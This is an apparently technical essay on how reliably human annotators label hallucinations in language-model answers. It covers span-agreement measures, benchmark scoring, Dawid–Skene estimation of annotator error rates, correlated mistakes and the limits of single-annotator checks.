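Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of characters both people marked divided by the number at least one of them marked. A's span has seven characters, counting the space, and B's four characters all lie inside it, so IoU is 4/7, or 0.57. Character F1 is twice the number of shared characters divided by the combined length of the two spans, which is 8/11, or 0.73. For a single pair of markings, F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so F1 is higher than IoU whenever the overlap is partial.

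Now suppose a third annotator, C, remembers that the 1911 prize was for chemistry and marks "Physics".

| Pair | Both marked | At least one marked | IoU | Character F1 | Same decision on all 51 characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 4 | 7 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 94% |
| A and C | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| B and C | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 78% |

All three annotators think the sentence contains a hallucination, so they agree completely at the level of the answer, but two of the three pairs marked no text in common. Agreement on an answer requires only that each person finds at least one error in it, while agreement on spans also requires them to mark the same errors with the same edges. IoU and F1 ignore text that both people left unmarked. The last column of the table counts that text as agreement, so B and C appear to agree on 78% of the characters even though their marked spans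 don't overlap.

In one SHEEP record, a model said that a black sheep was grazing with its head lowered. Of the three annotators marking invented content, one marked four short stretches totalling 90 characters, another marked two stretches totalling 111, and the third marked the whole answer. They agree fully that the answer is hallucinated, but the average pairwise IoU of their marked text is about 0.59.

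Other datasets have similar gaps. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) report in *When Models Lie, We Learn* that annotators of RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, reached 91.8% agreement at response level but only 78.8% at span level. In translation, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of at most 0.51 between rounds of human error marking. When annotators labelled unsupported claims in scientific papers, some found the same problem but marked spans of different lengths, and others marked nothing (*Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing*, 2026).

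### How Mu-SHROOM uses several people's spans

Mu-SHROOM was a contest in finding hallucinated spans in 14 languages (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025). The organisers wrote questions from Wikipedia pages, collected answers from 38 models and picked answers that seemed to contain hallucinations. At least three people then marked the unsupported text in each answer, following guidelines to mark the fewest characters that would have to change to make the answer correct.

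Under this rule, annotators would mark the date in the Curie sentence, because correcting it changes only two digits, whereas "Chemistry" would replace a whole word. A rule like this should make annotators more consistent, but the amount of text a correction changes doesn't indicate which fact the model got wrong.

Vázquez and colleagues report agreement as IoU, but their formula is more lenient than the usual one. It takes every character that at least one annotator marked and averages the share of annotators who marked it, so three people who never mark the same character would still score 0.33. For A and B, it gives 0.79 instead of 0.57. For all three annotators, it gives 0.43, while the average of their pairwise IoUs is 0.19.

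On the test data, this measure was lowest for English (0.49) and Spanish (0.51) and highest for Italian (0.87). The gap is partly due to English, Spanish and Chinese having more annotators per answer, because a character that only one person marks lowers the average further in a larger group. Agreement rose when the organisers recalculated it with smaller random groups. They don't think group size accounts for the whole gap, and suggest that differences in working conditions may also have contributed.

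The organisers' main score for detectors was the IoU between the detector's spans and the characters that more than half of the annotators had marked. They also scored detectors by the rank correlation between the detector's probability for each character and the soft label. For the Curie sentence, the majority label is "1911", which two of the three annotators marked. A detector that marks only "1911" gets an IoU of 1, and one that marks only "Physics" gets 0, but their correlations are nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.57.

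The two scores also diverged in the contest. The winning system for Spanish had an IoU of 0.53 and a correlation of 0.01, while one English entry had a correlation of 0.42 and an IoU of 0.03. The official ranking used IoU, and used correlation only to break ties.

### What makes a task easy

Several recent datasets report high agreement, often on tasks made much easier. HalluScore, one of the two datasets behind *Halluscoring 2026*, has 14,059 answers from 17 models, which two annotators compared with verified answers and supporting evidence. In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert a single error into each text. Rykov and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark spans in their PsiloQA dataset, and three people marked 100 of the English answers as a check.

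| Dataset | Item | Annotators | Statistic | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalluScore, in *Halluscoring 2026* | Answer, with a verified answer to compare | 2 | Cohen's kappa | 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model |
| Halluverse-M3, by Abdaljalil and colleagues | Text with one inserted error, beside the original | 2 per language | Cohen's kappa | English 0.83, Arabic 0.79, Turkish 0.76, Hindi 0.74 |
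| PsiloQA, by Rykov and colleagues | Spans in 100 answers | 3 | Average pairwise IoU | 0.77 |
| SHEEP, by Mickus and colleagues | Human-written answer about an image | 3 | Free-marginal alpha | 0.57 |
| SHEEP, by Mickus and colleagues | Randomly chosen model answer about an image | 3 | Free-marginal alpha | 0.41 |

A verified answer helps most, because annotators no longer have to find out what is true, but they still need some judgement. One HalluScore question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and the model answered 1945. The verified answer is that he graduated from the University of Damascus in 1945. The model's answer is labelled "hallucinated" even though the year matches, presumably because the model accepted the false premise. An annotator who compared only the years would have labelled it "not hallucinated".

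In Halluverse-M3, annotators could compare the edited text with the original. They still had to decide whether the error concerned a name, a relation or a whole invented statement, or whether the edit had failed to produce a clear hallucination. The lower kappas for Turkish and Hindi may partly reflect edits that broke the grammar, which were more common in those languages. None of these figures measures how well the same people would find errors in unedited model output, where they wouldn't know how many errors to expect or have a correct version for comparison.

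PsiloQA's spans are mostly shorter than five words, and most of its hallucinated answers contain only one span. Annotators have few places to mark and little room to differ on where a span starts and ends, so an IoU of 0.77 is easier to reach than in a long biography.

SHEEP is the best test of how much the choice of items affects agreement, because the same group of annotators labelled three kinds of answer to questions from the same sources. Some were random model outputs, and others were outputs that another model had preselected as likely to contain particular kinds of error. People wrote the rest and were told to include one kind of mistake that a reader could detect from the image. Agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination was 0.41 for the random answers, 0.46 for the preselected ones and 0.57 for the human-written ones.

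These alphas are "free-marginal", meaning they assume chance agreement of 50% whatever the prevalence. Pairs of annotators therefore agreed on about 70.5%, 73% and 78.5% of answers. As with AC1, lopsided labels can raise the figure. Two people who each flagged 80% of answers at random would agree on 68% of them and score 0.36. The increase for human-written answers is probably real, however, because agreement on the type of error, which Mickus and colleagues measured with the standard alpha, rose in the same order. Annotators agreed on fewer than four in five answers even when every answer contained a deliberate, discoverable mistake.

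### Separate labels for doubtful cases

FaithBench has 750 summaries by ten models, chosen mainly because automatic detectors disagreed about them. Two or three annotators marked the suspect spans in each summary and gave each span one of three labels:

- "Unwanted" is for clear hallucinations that the reader would not accept.
- "Benign" is for content that the passage doesn't support but that common knowledge or reasoning does, such as adding "Joe" to a report about President Biden.
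- "Questionable" is for cases like the late train, where the answer depends on whom you ask.

Each summary takes the worst label among its spans, or "consistent" if no spans are marked. Alpha was 0.749 with only the consistent and unwanted classes. It fell to 0.679 when "benign" was added as a third class, and to 0.582 when "questionable" was the third class instead and "benign" counted as consistent. These figures appear to have been calculated after the discussion round, so independent agreement was probably lower. Bao and colleagues take the drop as a sign that borderline cases are subjective, which justifies labelling them separately. But the drop also means that annotators often disagree about which cases are borderline.

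The grey labels have a large effect on the results. When only unwanted hallucinations were counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 48% of these deliberately difficult summaries and tied for third place among the ten models. Adding questionable cases raised its rate to 61%, and adding benign ones raised it to 83%, which put it seventh. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate rose from 44% to 61%, and it moved from second place to first. Yes-or-no labels would have hidden how much the ranking depended on the definition. Huang and Lane reduced the FaithBench labels to yes or no when they added the dataset to their pooled benchmark, so their benchmark lacks this information.

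### Rewriting answers instead of marking them

Liu, Chen and colleagues thought annotators would be more attentive if they had to correct the text instead of only marking spans in it. They asked 40 participants to correct 15 answers each from the 150 Chinese test answers in Mu-SHROOM, using either Google or GPT-4o to check facts. Each answer was rewritten four times, and every token (a word or part of a word) that a participant deleted counted as hallucinated.

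The table gives the average number of hallucinated tokens per answer, depending on how many annotators had to agree.

| Share of annotators required | Marking spans | Rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

Agreement was also higher with rewriting, at 0.756 against 0.462. These figures are observed agreement on individual tokens, not corrected for chance. Two people who tossed a coin for every token would agree on about half of them, so 0.462 is very low. This could happen if some annotators marked most of an answer while others marked very little.

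The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. The original annotators were different people and could consult only Wikipedia. There were also up to six of them per answer, and unanimity is harder to reach with six people than with four. Participants using Google deleted about as much as those using GPT-4o, so the choice between those tools probably mattered little, but neither group worked under the original conditions.

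The two methods also count different things. Mu-SHROOM annotators had instructions to mark as little as possible, while a rewriter also deletes whatever no longer fits after a correction. In one example, a model named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it won the Palme d'Or. The participant replaced the title with *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize, although *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* did win it. Some of the extra "hallucinations" are therefore side effects of correcting another error.

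Rewriting probably helps people notice errors. All four people who rewrote the Konchalovsky answer removed a nonsensical passage that a few of the span annotators had missed. A fairer test would randomly assign people from one pool to the two methods, give them the same tools, and check their results against errors that experts had already confirmed.

### Individual labels or one settled label

Publishing every annotator's labels lets other researchers choose how many annotators must mark text before it counts as hallucinated. In the Chinese Mu-SHROOM answers, the average hallucinated text shrinks from 195 tokens when half of the annotators must agree to 30 when all of them must. Researchers can also use the individual labels to identify annotators who work differently from everyone else, such as the reviewer who kept 78.8% of the planted errors, and to test whether a detector is less confident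 about items on which annotators disagree.

The case for one settled label is strongest for questions of fact. Curie's physics prize was in 1903 however many annotators overlook a wrong date, and a detector shouldn't lose points for being more certain than they were. A settled label can also draw on evidence that the annotators didn't have. Soft labels from small groups are also imprecise. If one of three annotators flags an item, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all similar annotators who would flag it runs from about 1% to 91%. Finally, someone deciding whether to publish an answer needs a yes-or-no label.

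These arguments support settling labels but don't justify withholding the individual ones, which already exist and are easy to release. Mickus and colleagues publish both kinds for SHEEP, along with annotators' comments and anonymous codes showing who marked what, though they keep the test labels private so that models can't be trained on them. The comments are valuable because a soft label of 0.67 doesn't show whether the third annotator made a mistake, followed another rule or had a good objection. Most FaithBench annotations include the annotator's reasons, which an adjudicator can use to correct mistakes while keeping reasonable disagreements in the data.

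## What repeated labels reveal that one label cannot

The number of wrong reference labels depends on the true prevalence of hallucinations and each annotator's error rates, neither of which agreement statistics measure. One set of labels is never enough to calculate these, however many answers it covers. Three sets can be enough, but only if the annotators' mistakes are unrelated, and in hallucination labelling they are often related.

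### One annotator, three unknowns

Suppose an annotator labels 10,000 answers and flags 2,000 of them. Some of those flags are on hallucinated answers and some may be on sound ones. Let π be the prevalence, r the annotator's recall, and f the false-flag rate, which is the share of sound answers that the annotator flags. Then:

flag rate = π × r + (1 − π) × f = 0.20

This is one equation with three unknowns, and very different situations satisfy it.

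| Prevalence | Recall | False-flag rate | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 12.2% | 45% |

Labelling another 10,000 answers would give a more precise estimate of the flag rate, but the equation would still have three unknowns. Anyone who reports a hallucination rate of 20% from these labels assumes that the missed hallucinations and the false flags are equal in number.

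Even with a detector's scores, one annotator's labels aren't enough to establish how well calibrated the detector is. A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match the true frequencies, so that, for example, 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability of being hallucinated really are. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, construct two situations in which the scores and one annotator's labels follow exactly the same pattern. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and the true frequencies is 12.5 percentage points in one and 15.6 in the other.

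### Two annotators, five unknowns

With two annotators, each answer falls into one of four groups: both flag it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The four shares add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. There are five unknowns, because each annotator has a recall and a false-flag rate. If the annotators' mistakes are unrelated, the share of answers that both flag is:

π × r(A) × r(B) + (1 − π) × f(A) × f(B)

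The other three shares have similar formulas.

In the rare set used earlier to illustrate kappa, both annotators flagged 2 of the 100 answers, each flagged another 5 alone, and neither flagged the remaining 88. Two opposite explanations fit these counts exactly.

| | Annotators miss a lot | Annotators flag too much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 24.5% | 1.7% |
| Recall of each annotator | 29% | 100% |
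| False-flag rate of each annotator | 0% | 5.4% |
| Hallucinated answers that neither flagged | about 12 | 0 |
| Sound answers that at least one flagged | 0 | about 10 |

In the first case, every flag is right, but about half of the hallucinations are not flagged. In the second, most of the flagged answers contain no hallucination. Observed agreement is 90% and kappa is 0.23 in both cases.

Higher agreement narrows the possibilities but doesn't show who is making the mistakes. A kappa of 0.80 on the balanced set is consistent with two annotators who are each right about 95% of the time, or with one who is always right and another who is right 90% of the time. Hanada and Futami give a more extreme example, in which two annotators agree on 62% of items and could have accuracies of 80% and 70%, or of 98% and 62.5%.

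Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two imperfect tests for a disease. One solution is to use outside information about at least two of the five unknowns, as *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* explains. This information can be wrong. Speybroeck, Praet and colleagues (2011), in *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence*, asked four experts how accurate several malaria tests were. The initial assumption that microscopy detects 70% to 100% of infections didn't fit the data from Vietnam, so the researchers lowered the bottom of the range to 40%. Someone building a hallucination dataset could instead plant known errors and count how many the annotators find, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

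Another solution is to split the items into two groups with different prevalence. Each group supplies three independent shares, and the second group adds only one unknown, its own prevalence. Hanada and Futami use this method, which goes back to a 1980 paper by Hui and Walter, and split the items by classifier score. The method works only if each annotator has the same error rates in both groups. That is doubtful for hallucinations, since the answers a detector scores as most suspicious probably contain the errors that people notice most easily. With six equations and six unknowns, there is also no spare equation for testing the assumption.

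### What a third annotator adds

Three annotators can produce eight combinations of labels. The shares of items with each combination sum to one, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each annotator. Speybroeck and colleagues tabulate these counts for different numbers of tests, and the same counts apply to annotators.

| Annotators per item | Independent shares | Unknowns if mistakes are unrelated | Unknowns if mistakes may be related |
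| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |

Suppose two colleagues label the same answers as the annotator who flagged 2,000 of 10,000, and are equally accurate. Each colleague will also flag about 2,000, but the overlap between the three annotators' flags depends on the underlying error rates.

| Annotators who flag the answer | Prevalence 20%, perfect labelling | Prevalence 40%, half missed, no false flags | Prevalence 20%, recall 80%, false-flag rate 5% |
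| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2,000 | 500 | 1,025 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,500 | 825 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,275 |
| 0 | 8,000 | 6,500 | 6,875 |

The three situations look identical from one annotator's labels and completely different from three.

Even with as many equations as unknowns, there are usually two mirror-image solutions, as *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* points out. The last column would also fit a prevalence of 80% and annotators who flag 5% of hallucinated answers and 80% of sound ones. Researchers can rule out this second solution by assuming that annotators flag hallucinated answers more often than sound ones. All three annotators must also be informative, because if one flags answers without regard to their content, the data are no better than two annotators' labels.

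Small samples also make recall estimates imprecise. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 hallucinations and an annotator finds 16. Even if all 20 were known, the 95% confidence interval for the annotator's recall would run from about 58% to 92%. An estimate based only on how annotators' flags overlap would be even less certain.

### The Dawid–Skene method

The standard way to estimate error rates from overlapping labels comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to know how accurately doctors recorded patients' histories when nobody knew the true answers. Their method starts with a guess about each item and repeatedly improves it:

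1. Give each answer a provisional probability of being hallucinated, such as the share of annotators who flagged it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the prevalence and each annotator's error rates. The prevalence is the average probability. An annotator's recall is the sum of the probabilities for the answers they flagged, divided by the sum for all answers. The false-flag rate is the same calculation with the probabilities of being sound.
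3. Use the estimated rates to update each answer's probability with Bayes' rule. Start with π for "hallucinated" and 1 − π for "sound". For each annotator who flagged the answer, multiply the first number by r and the second by f. For each who cleared it, multiply by 1 − r and 1 − f. The new probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

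For the last column of the previous table, the starting probabilities add up to 2,000, so the first estimate of prevalence is 20%. Each annotator flagged all 1,025 of the answers with three flags, 550 of those with two and 425 of those with one. The probabilities for these answers add up to 1,025 + 550 × 2/3 + 425 × 1/3 = 1,533, which gives a recall of 1,533/2,000, or 77%. The first estimate of the false-flag rate is 467/8,000, or 5.8%.

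For an answer with two flags, step 3 compares 0.20 × 0.767 × 0.767 × 0.233 = 0.0274 for "hallucinated" with 0.80 × 0.058 × 0.058 × 0.942 = 0.0026 for "sound". This raises the probability that the answer is hallucinated from 67% to 91%.

| Flags | Starting probability | After one round | Final probability | Hallucinated answers in this group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1,024 of 1,025 |
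| 2 | 67% | 91% | 93% | 768 of 825 |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 15% | 192 of 1,275 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 16 of 6,875 |

The estimates converge to a prevalence of 20%, a recall of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5%, which are the rates used to produce the table.

A lone annotator with these error rates would be correct on 80% of the 2,000 flagged answers, with no indication of which 400 were wrong. With three annotators, most of the doubt is confined to the 1,275 answers that only one of them flagged, so a careful reviewer could start with those.

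Annotators in this example are equally accurate, so counting flags would have put the answers in the same order. The method is more useful when annotators differ. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example that translates easily to hallucinations. Prevalence is 20%, and three annotators have these error rates:

| Annotator | Recall | False-flag rate | Label |
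| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75% | 40% | hallucinated |
| B | 65% | 30% | hallucinated |
| C | 90% | 20% | not hallucinated |

The majority says "hallucinated", but the probability is only 11%. A and B often flag sound answers, and C rarely misses a hallucination.

Passonneau and Carpenter tested the method on the meanings of 45 English words, collecting up to 25 labels per sentence from untrained crowd workers. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of these words, with an alpha below 0.50 for 20 of them. For 42 of the 45 words, the method still gave one meaning a probability above 99% in at least 80% of the sentences. The crowd labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the trained annotators, who mostly worked alone. However, the probabilities are reliable only if the workers' mistakes were unrelated. If many workers misunderstood a meaning in the same way, the method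 would assign a high probability to the wrong meaning.

Hanada and Futami tested the approach on photographs that had each been labelled by three people, whose mistakes may have been related. They adjusted an image classifier's probabilities to match the average human label. The classifier improved when judged against those human labels but got worse against the dataset's reference labels. When they corrected the human labels using estimated error rates before making the adjustment, the classifier improved against the reference labels. The method can therefore help even when its assumptions may not hold exactly, at least for telling animals from vehicles, which is much easier than finding a wrong date in a long answer.

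### Shared blind spots

The calculations above assume that annotators' mistakes are independent given the truth. If an answer is hallucinated, B must be equally likely to miss it whether or not A did.

Annotators' errors are unlikely to be independent for hallucinations, because some hallucinations are much easier to see than others. Most people will notice a wrong country in a biography, but few will notice a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Diagnostic tests have a similar problem. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes that every test for a disease may work better on severe cases, and that ignoring the resulting dependence can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. Passonneau and Carpenter found that annotators labelling names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones. Annotators may also make the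 same errors because they had the same training, misread the same guideline or relied on the same incorrect web page.

Suppose 1,000 of the 8,000 supposedly sound answers in the worked example contain fabricated citations that none of the three annotators can recognise. The annotators treat these answers like sound ones and flag 5% of them. The numbers of answers with three, two, one and no flags don't change, so neither do the Dawid–Skene estimates.

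| | Dawid–Skene estimate | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 20% | 30% |
| Recall | 80% | 55% |
| False-flag rate | 5% | 5% |

The method divides answers into those that annotators tend to flag and those they don't. It doesn't show that some of the second group are hallucinated. With four or more annotators there are more equations than unknowns, so a researcher can check whether the labels fit the assumption of independence. That check can reveal some kinds of shared error, but it misses this one because these labels fit perfectly. Finding the fabricated citations requires outside evidence, such as the results of looking up every reference.

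Most recent research on shared errors concerns LLM judges, which often have similar training data and prompts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to only about two independent ones. To measure the effect on accuracy, the researchers estimated each judge's error rates on 1,000 items with known labels. They then simulated judges with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, allowing for the difficulty of each item, and compared the accuracy of the simulated and real majority votes. The same test would work for human annotators, but it requires reference labels that they didn't produce.

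Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, construct an example with three judges where assuming independence gives the wrong label with near certainty, even with the correct error rate for each judge. Their method, which models the dependence between judges, outperformed majority voting and Dawid–Skene on three real datasets. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to estimate how often two AI systems made the same mistake about film reviews, and most of the estimates were too low.

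Adding more annotators of the same kind helps less and less. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × γ)

Here γ is the correlation between votes. When γ is 0.2, three annotators give about as much information as 2.1 independent ones, and no number of annotators gives more than 5 independent ones would. Human annotators may be less alike than language models, but a fourth person with different expertise or better search tools is still likely to add more than one from the same training session.

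### Majority votes and single flags

If three annotators make unrelated mistakes and have the same recall r, a majority vote finds 3r² − 2r³ of the hallucinations. This is higher than r only if r is above 50%. If each annotator misses most hallucinations, most hallucinations will get at most one flag, so the majority vote will clear them.

The alternative is to count an answer as hallucinated if anyone flags it. The table compares the rules when annotators have a false-flag rate of 5%.

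| Rule | Hallucinations found if recall is 80% | Hallucinations found if recall is 20% | Sound answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One annotator | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Majority of three | 90% | 10% | 0.7% |
| Any of three | 99% | 49% | 14% |
| All three | 51% | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The majority rule is better than a single annotator in both respects when each annotator's recall is 80%, but when recall is 20%, it finds only half as many hallucinations as one annotator. Adding annotators makes this worse, and a majority of nine would find only 2% of the hallucinations.

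A recall of 20% is plausible for long answers. Cecil and Freedman (2026) found in *Beyond Majority Vote* that the first annotators to read medical chatbot answers missed most of the errors that adjudicators later confirmed.

With 10,000 answers, a prevalence of 20% and a recall of 20%, the any-flag rule finds 976 of the 2,000 hallucinations but also flags 1,141 sound answers. The majority rule finds 208 and flags 58 sound answers. The majority rule makes fewer mistakes in total, 1,850 compared with 2,165. But labelling every answer "not hallucinated" would also beat the any-flag rule on this measure, with 2,000 mistakes.

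The best rule therefore depends on the false-flag rate. If each annotator flags 1% of sound answers instead of 5%, the any-flag rule still finds 976 hallucinations and wrongly flags only 238 answers. At this prevalence and recall, a lone flag is more likely to be right than wrong when the false-flag rate is below about 3.4%. A lone flag from someone who has found a contradicting source deserves more weight than one from someone with a vague suspicion.

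When false flags are common, the any-flag rule works better for choosing answers to review than for assigning final labels. In the example with a 5% false-flag rate, a reviewer would read 2,117 answers instead of 10,000 and could remove most of the false flags. The reviewer would still miss the 1,024 hallucinations that nobody flagged.

### Labelling TRIVIA+

TRIVIA+ is a useful test because its builders collected several labels per item and measured their annotators' accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* reports that 18 annotators fluent in English completed two rounds of training, during which the researchers audited their work and gave feedback on systematic errors. At the end of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two annotators agreed.

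The annotators compared every sentence of an answer with a source text and labelled it "supported", "contradicted", "not mentioned" or "supplementary". The last label was for remarks that don't address the question, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article". Labelling then took place in two stages:

- For the first third of the data, two people labelled each item. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it. If there still weren't three matching labels out of four, another two did, for a maximum of six.
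- The researchers then used Dawid–Skene to identify several poorly performing annotators and removed them. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each item in the other two thirds of the data.

A majority of annotators decided the label for each sentence, and the whole answer received the strictest of these labels. In one example, an answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gave the right dates and place but added that there were "over 50,000 casualties". The source text didn't give a casualty figure, so the answer counted as unfaithful. Of the 3,224 answers in the final dataset, 1,123 were labelled unfaithful.

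When an answer takes the strictest label given to any of its sentences, each extra sentence adds a chance of a false flag, which is a good reason for the builders to require a majority on each sentence. If a lone annotator flags 5% of sound sentences, 23% of sound five-sentence answers will have at least one false flag. Requiring a majority of three annotators lowers this to about 4%, while accepting a flag from any one of the three raises it to 54%.

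In the first stage, nobody else labelled an item once the first two annotators agreed. If the annotators were as accurate as they had been at the end of training, about one in nine of these labels would be wrong.

The two accuracy figures also allow a rough test of whether annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose the figures refer to a yes-or-no label, and annotators are equally accurate on hallucinated and sound items. If their mistakes were independent, two annotators with 77% accuracy would both be right on 59% of items and both be wrong on 5%. When they agreed, they would be right 92% of the time (0.593/(0.593 + 0.053)). The actual figure is 89%, which implies that both were wrong on nearly 8% of items.

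This is only weak evidence of shared mistakes. If the 89% came from 200 items, for example, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 84% to 93%. The annotators may also have been better at recognising sound items than hallucinated ones. If 35% of items were hallucinated, and each annotator caught 55% of those and wrongly flagged 11% of the sound ones, each would still be 77% accurate, and the labels on which two annotators agreed would be 89% accurate even if their mistakes were unrelated.

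The two explanations imply different results for a majority vote of three. If recall were 77% and mistakes were nearly independent, the vote would find close to 87% of the hallucinations. If recall were 55%, the vote would find only 57%. The published averages fit both possibilities, just as the counts in the rare set fit two opposite explanations.

The 92% baseline would also be wrong if the accuracy figures refer to the four sentence labels, because two people who make unrelated mistakes will rarely choose the same wrong label out of three. If they chose evenly among the wrong labels, they would be right 97% of the time when they agreed, and 89% would look like much stronger evidence of shared mistakes. Some wrong labels are more tempting than others, so the right baseline is probably between 92% and 97%.

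Fleiss' kappa was 0.46 on cases with three independent votes. Annotators who made errors independently and were 77% accurate on both classes would reach only about 0.27 on a yes-or-no label at 35% prevalence. They would need to be about 85% accurate to reach 0.46. Training and the removal of weaker annotators could explain the higher kappa, but so could shared mistakes, which raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

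Using Dawid–Skene to decide which annotators to remove can also exclude a careful one, because it estimates each person's accuracy largely from how their labels relate to everyone else's. In the earlier example, a more careful annotator might recognise 800 of the 1,000 fabricated citations. If the other annotators still determine the estimated labels, those 800 correct flags will count as false, and the careful annotator's false-flag rate will appear to be about 14% instead of 5%. Before removing someone with unusual labels, a project should check a sample of their lone flags against the sources.

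TRIVIA+ includes four sets of deliberately noisy labels for testing detectors, but other researchers would need the individual votes to estimate each annotator's recall and false-flag rate.

### Labelling the same items again

Having an annotator relabel old items tests how stable their labels are, but researchers seldom report the results. *Consistency is Key* (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. More than half of these were about machine translation.

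In the same study, 16 crowd workers labelled 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The researchers drew the items from four tasks, choosing ones on which earlier annotators had disagreed. On average, workers repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, while two different workers agreed 66.7% of the time. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is similar to checking an answer against a source. On that task, workers agreed with themselves 72.6% of the time and with each other 58.6% of the time, so they changed their own labels about two thirds as often as they differed from someone else.

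These rates are probably higher than for typical items, because the researchers selected difficult ones. Even so, they suggest that much of the apparent disagreement between two annotators may come from each annotator's own inconsistency. Projects that rely on one annotator have the same inconsistency in their labels, but readers can't see it.

Changed labels also give a minimum error rate. If a question has one right answer and an annotator answers it differently on two occasions, at least one of the labels is wrong. An annotator who changes 27% of their labels therefore has an average error rate of at least 13.5% across the two rounds. Changed labels don't give a maximum, because the annotator may have given the same wrong label twice.

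The gap between rounds needs to be long enough for the annotator to forget the first label. Of the 56 papers, 15 didn't give enough information to work out the gap, and in most of the others the second round took place in the same session as the first. Two papers that compared different gaps found that consistency fell as the gap got longer, so high consistency within a single session may mostly reflect memory.

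*Consistency is Key* also proposes combining the two kinds of agreement to explain why people disagree. If annotators are consistent with themselves but differ from each other, they may have different but reasonable views. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the item may be ambiguous or the work careless. The study's test didn't support this. Two experts found it very hard to agree on which items were ambiguous, subjective or straightforward, and the categories they settled on didn't explain the agreement rates.

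In theory, having a lone annotator label every answer three times could reveal their error rates. The shares of answers with zero, one, two and three flags provide three independent figures. Because the same person labels each time, there are only three unknowns: the share of answers that contain hallucinations, the annotator's recall and their false-flag rate. But this works only if the annotator's mistakes are independent each time, and people's mistakes often come from their beliefs or their understanding of the task, which can lead them to repeat the same ones.

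The annotator in the earlier example has a recall of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5%, at a prevalence of 20%. Two rounds of that annotator's labels will match on 86% of answers if every mistake is a momentary slip, and on 100% if every mistake comes from a fixed belief. In the second case, the annotator will still have missed a fifth of the hallucinations.

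## What a check by one annotator establishes

Many hallucination datasets depend on one person's judgement at some stage. That person may label every answer, check a sample of a machine's labels or inspect the finished dataset. Each check supports a different, fairly narrow claim, which depends on which items the person saw and whether they could see the existing labels.

### One main annotator and an overlap subset

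Valjakka and colleagues at the University of Helsinki built a dataset of 900 answers by putting the same 300 questions to three small language models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The questions came in roughly equal numbers from the public sets TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception). A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the table breaks down the agreement between the two annotators.

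| Question set | Answers labelled twice | Conflicting labels | Cohen's kappa | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 99 | 9 | 0.796 | 0.618 to 0.935 |
| HotpotQA | 102 | 6 | 0.832 | 0.642 to 0.968 |
| TruthfulQA | 99 | 14 | 0.690 | 0.544 to 0.816 |
| All | 300 | 29 | 0.808 | 0.729 to 0.879 |

These figures are good evidence that a second person following the same guidelines would give about 90% of the answers the same label. The subset covered all three question sets and all three models, so it's reasonable to extend the result to the other 600 answers. At the same rate, a second annotator would label about 58 of them differently, including 28 answers to TruthfulQA questions. Because of sampling error, the total could plausibly be from about 40 to 80.

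The overlap subset doesn't show how many of the main annotator's labels are wrong. Every later result in the study uses those labels, and nobody settled the 29 conflicts. None of the 900 labels is wrong if the main annotator was always right, about 87 are wrong if the second annotator was always right, and about 46 are wrong if both were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes.

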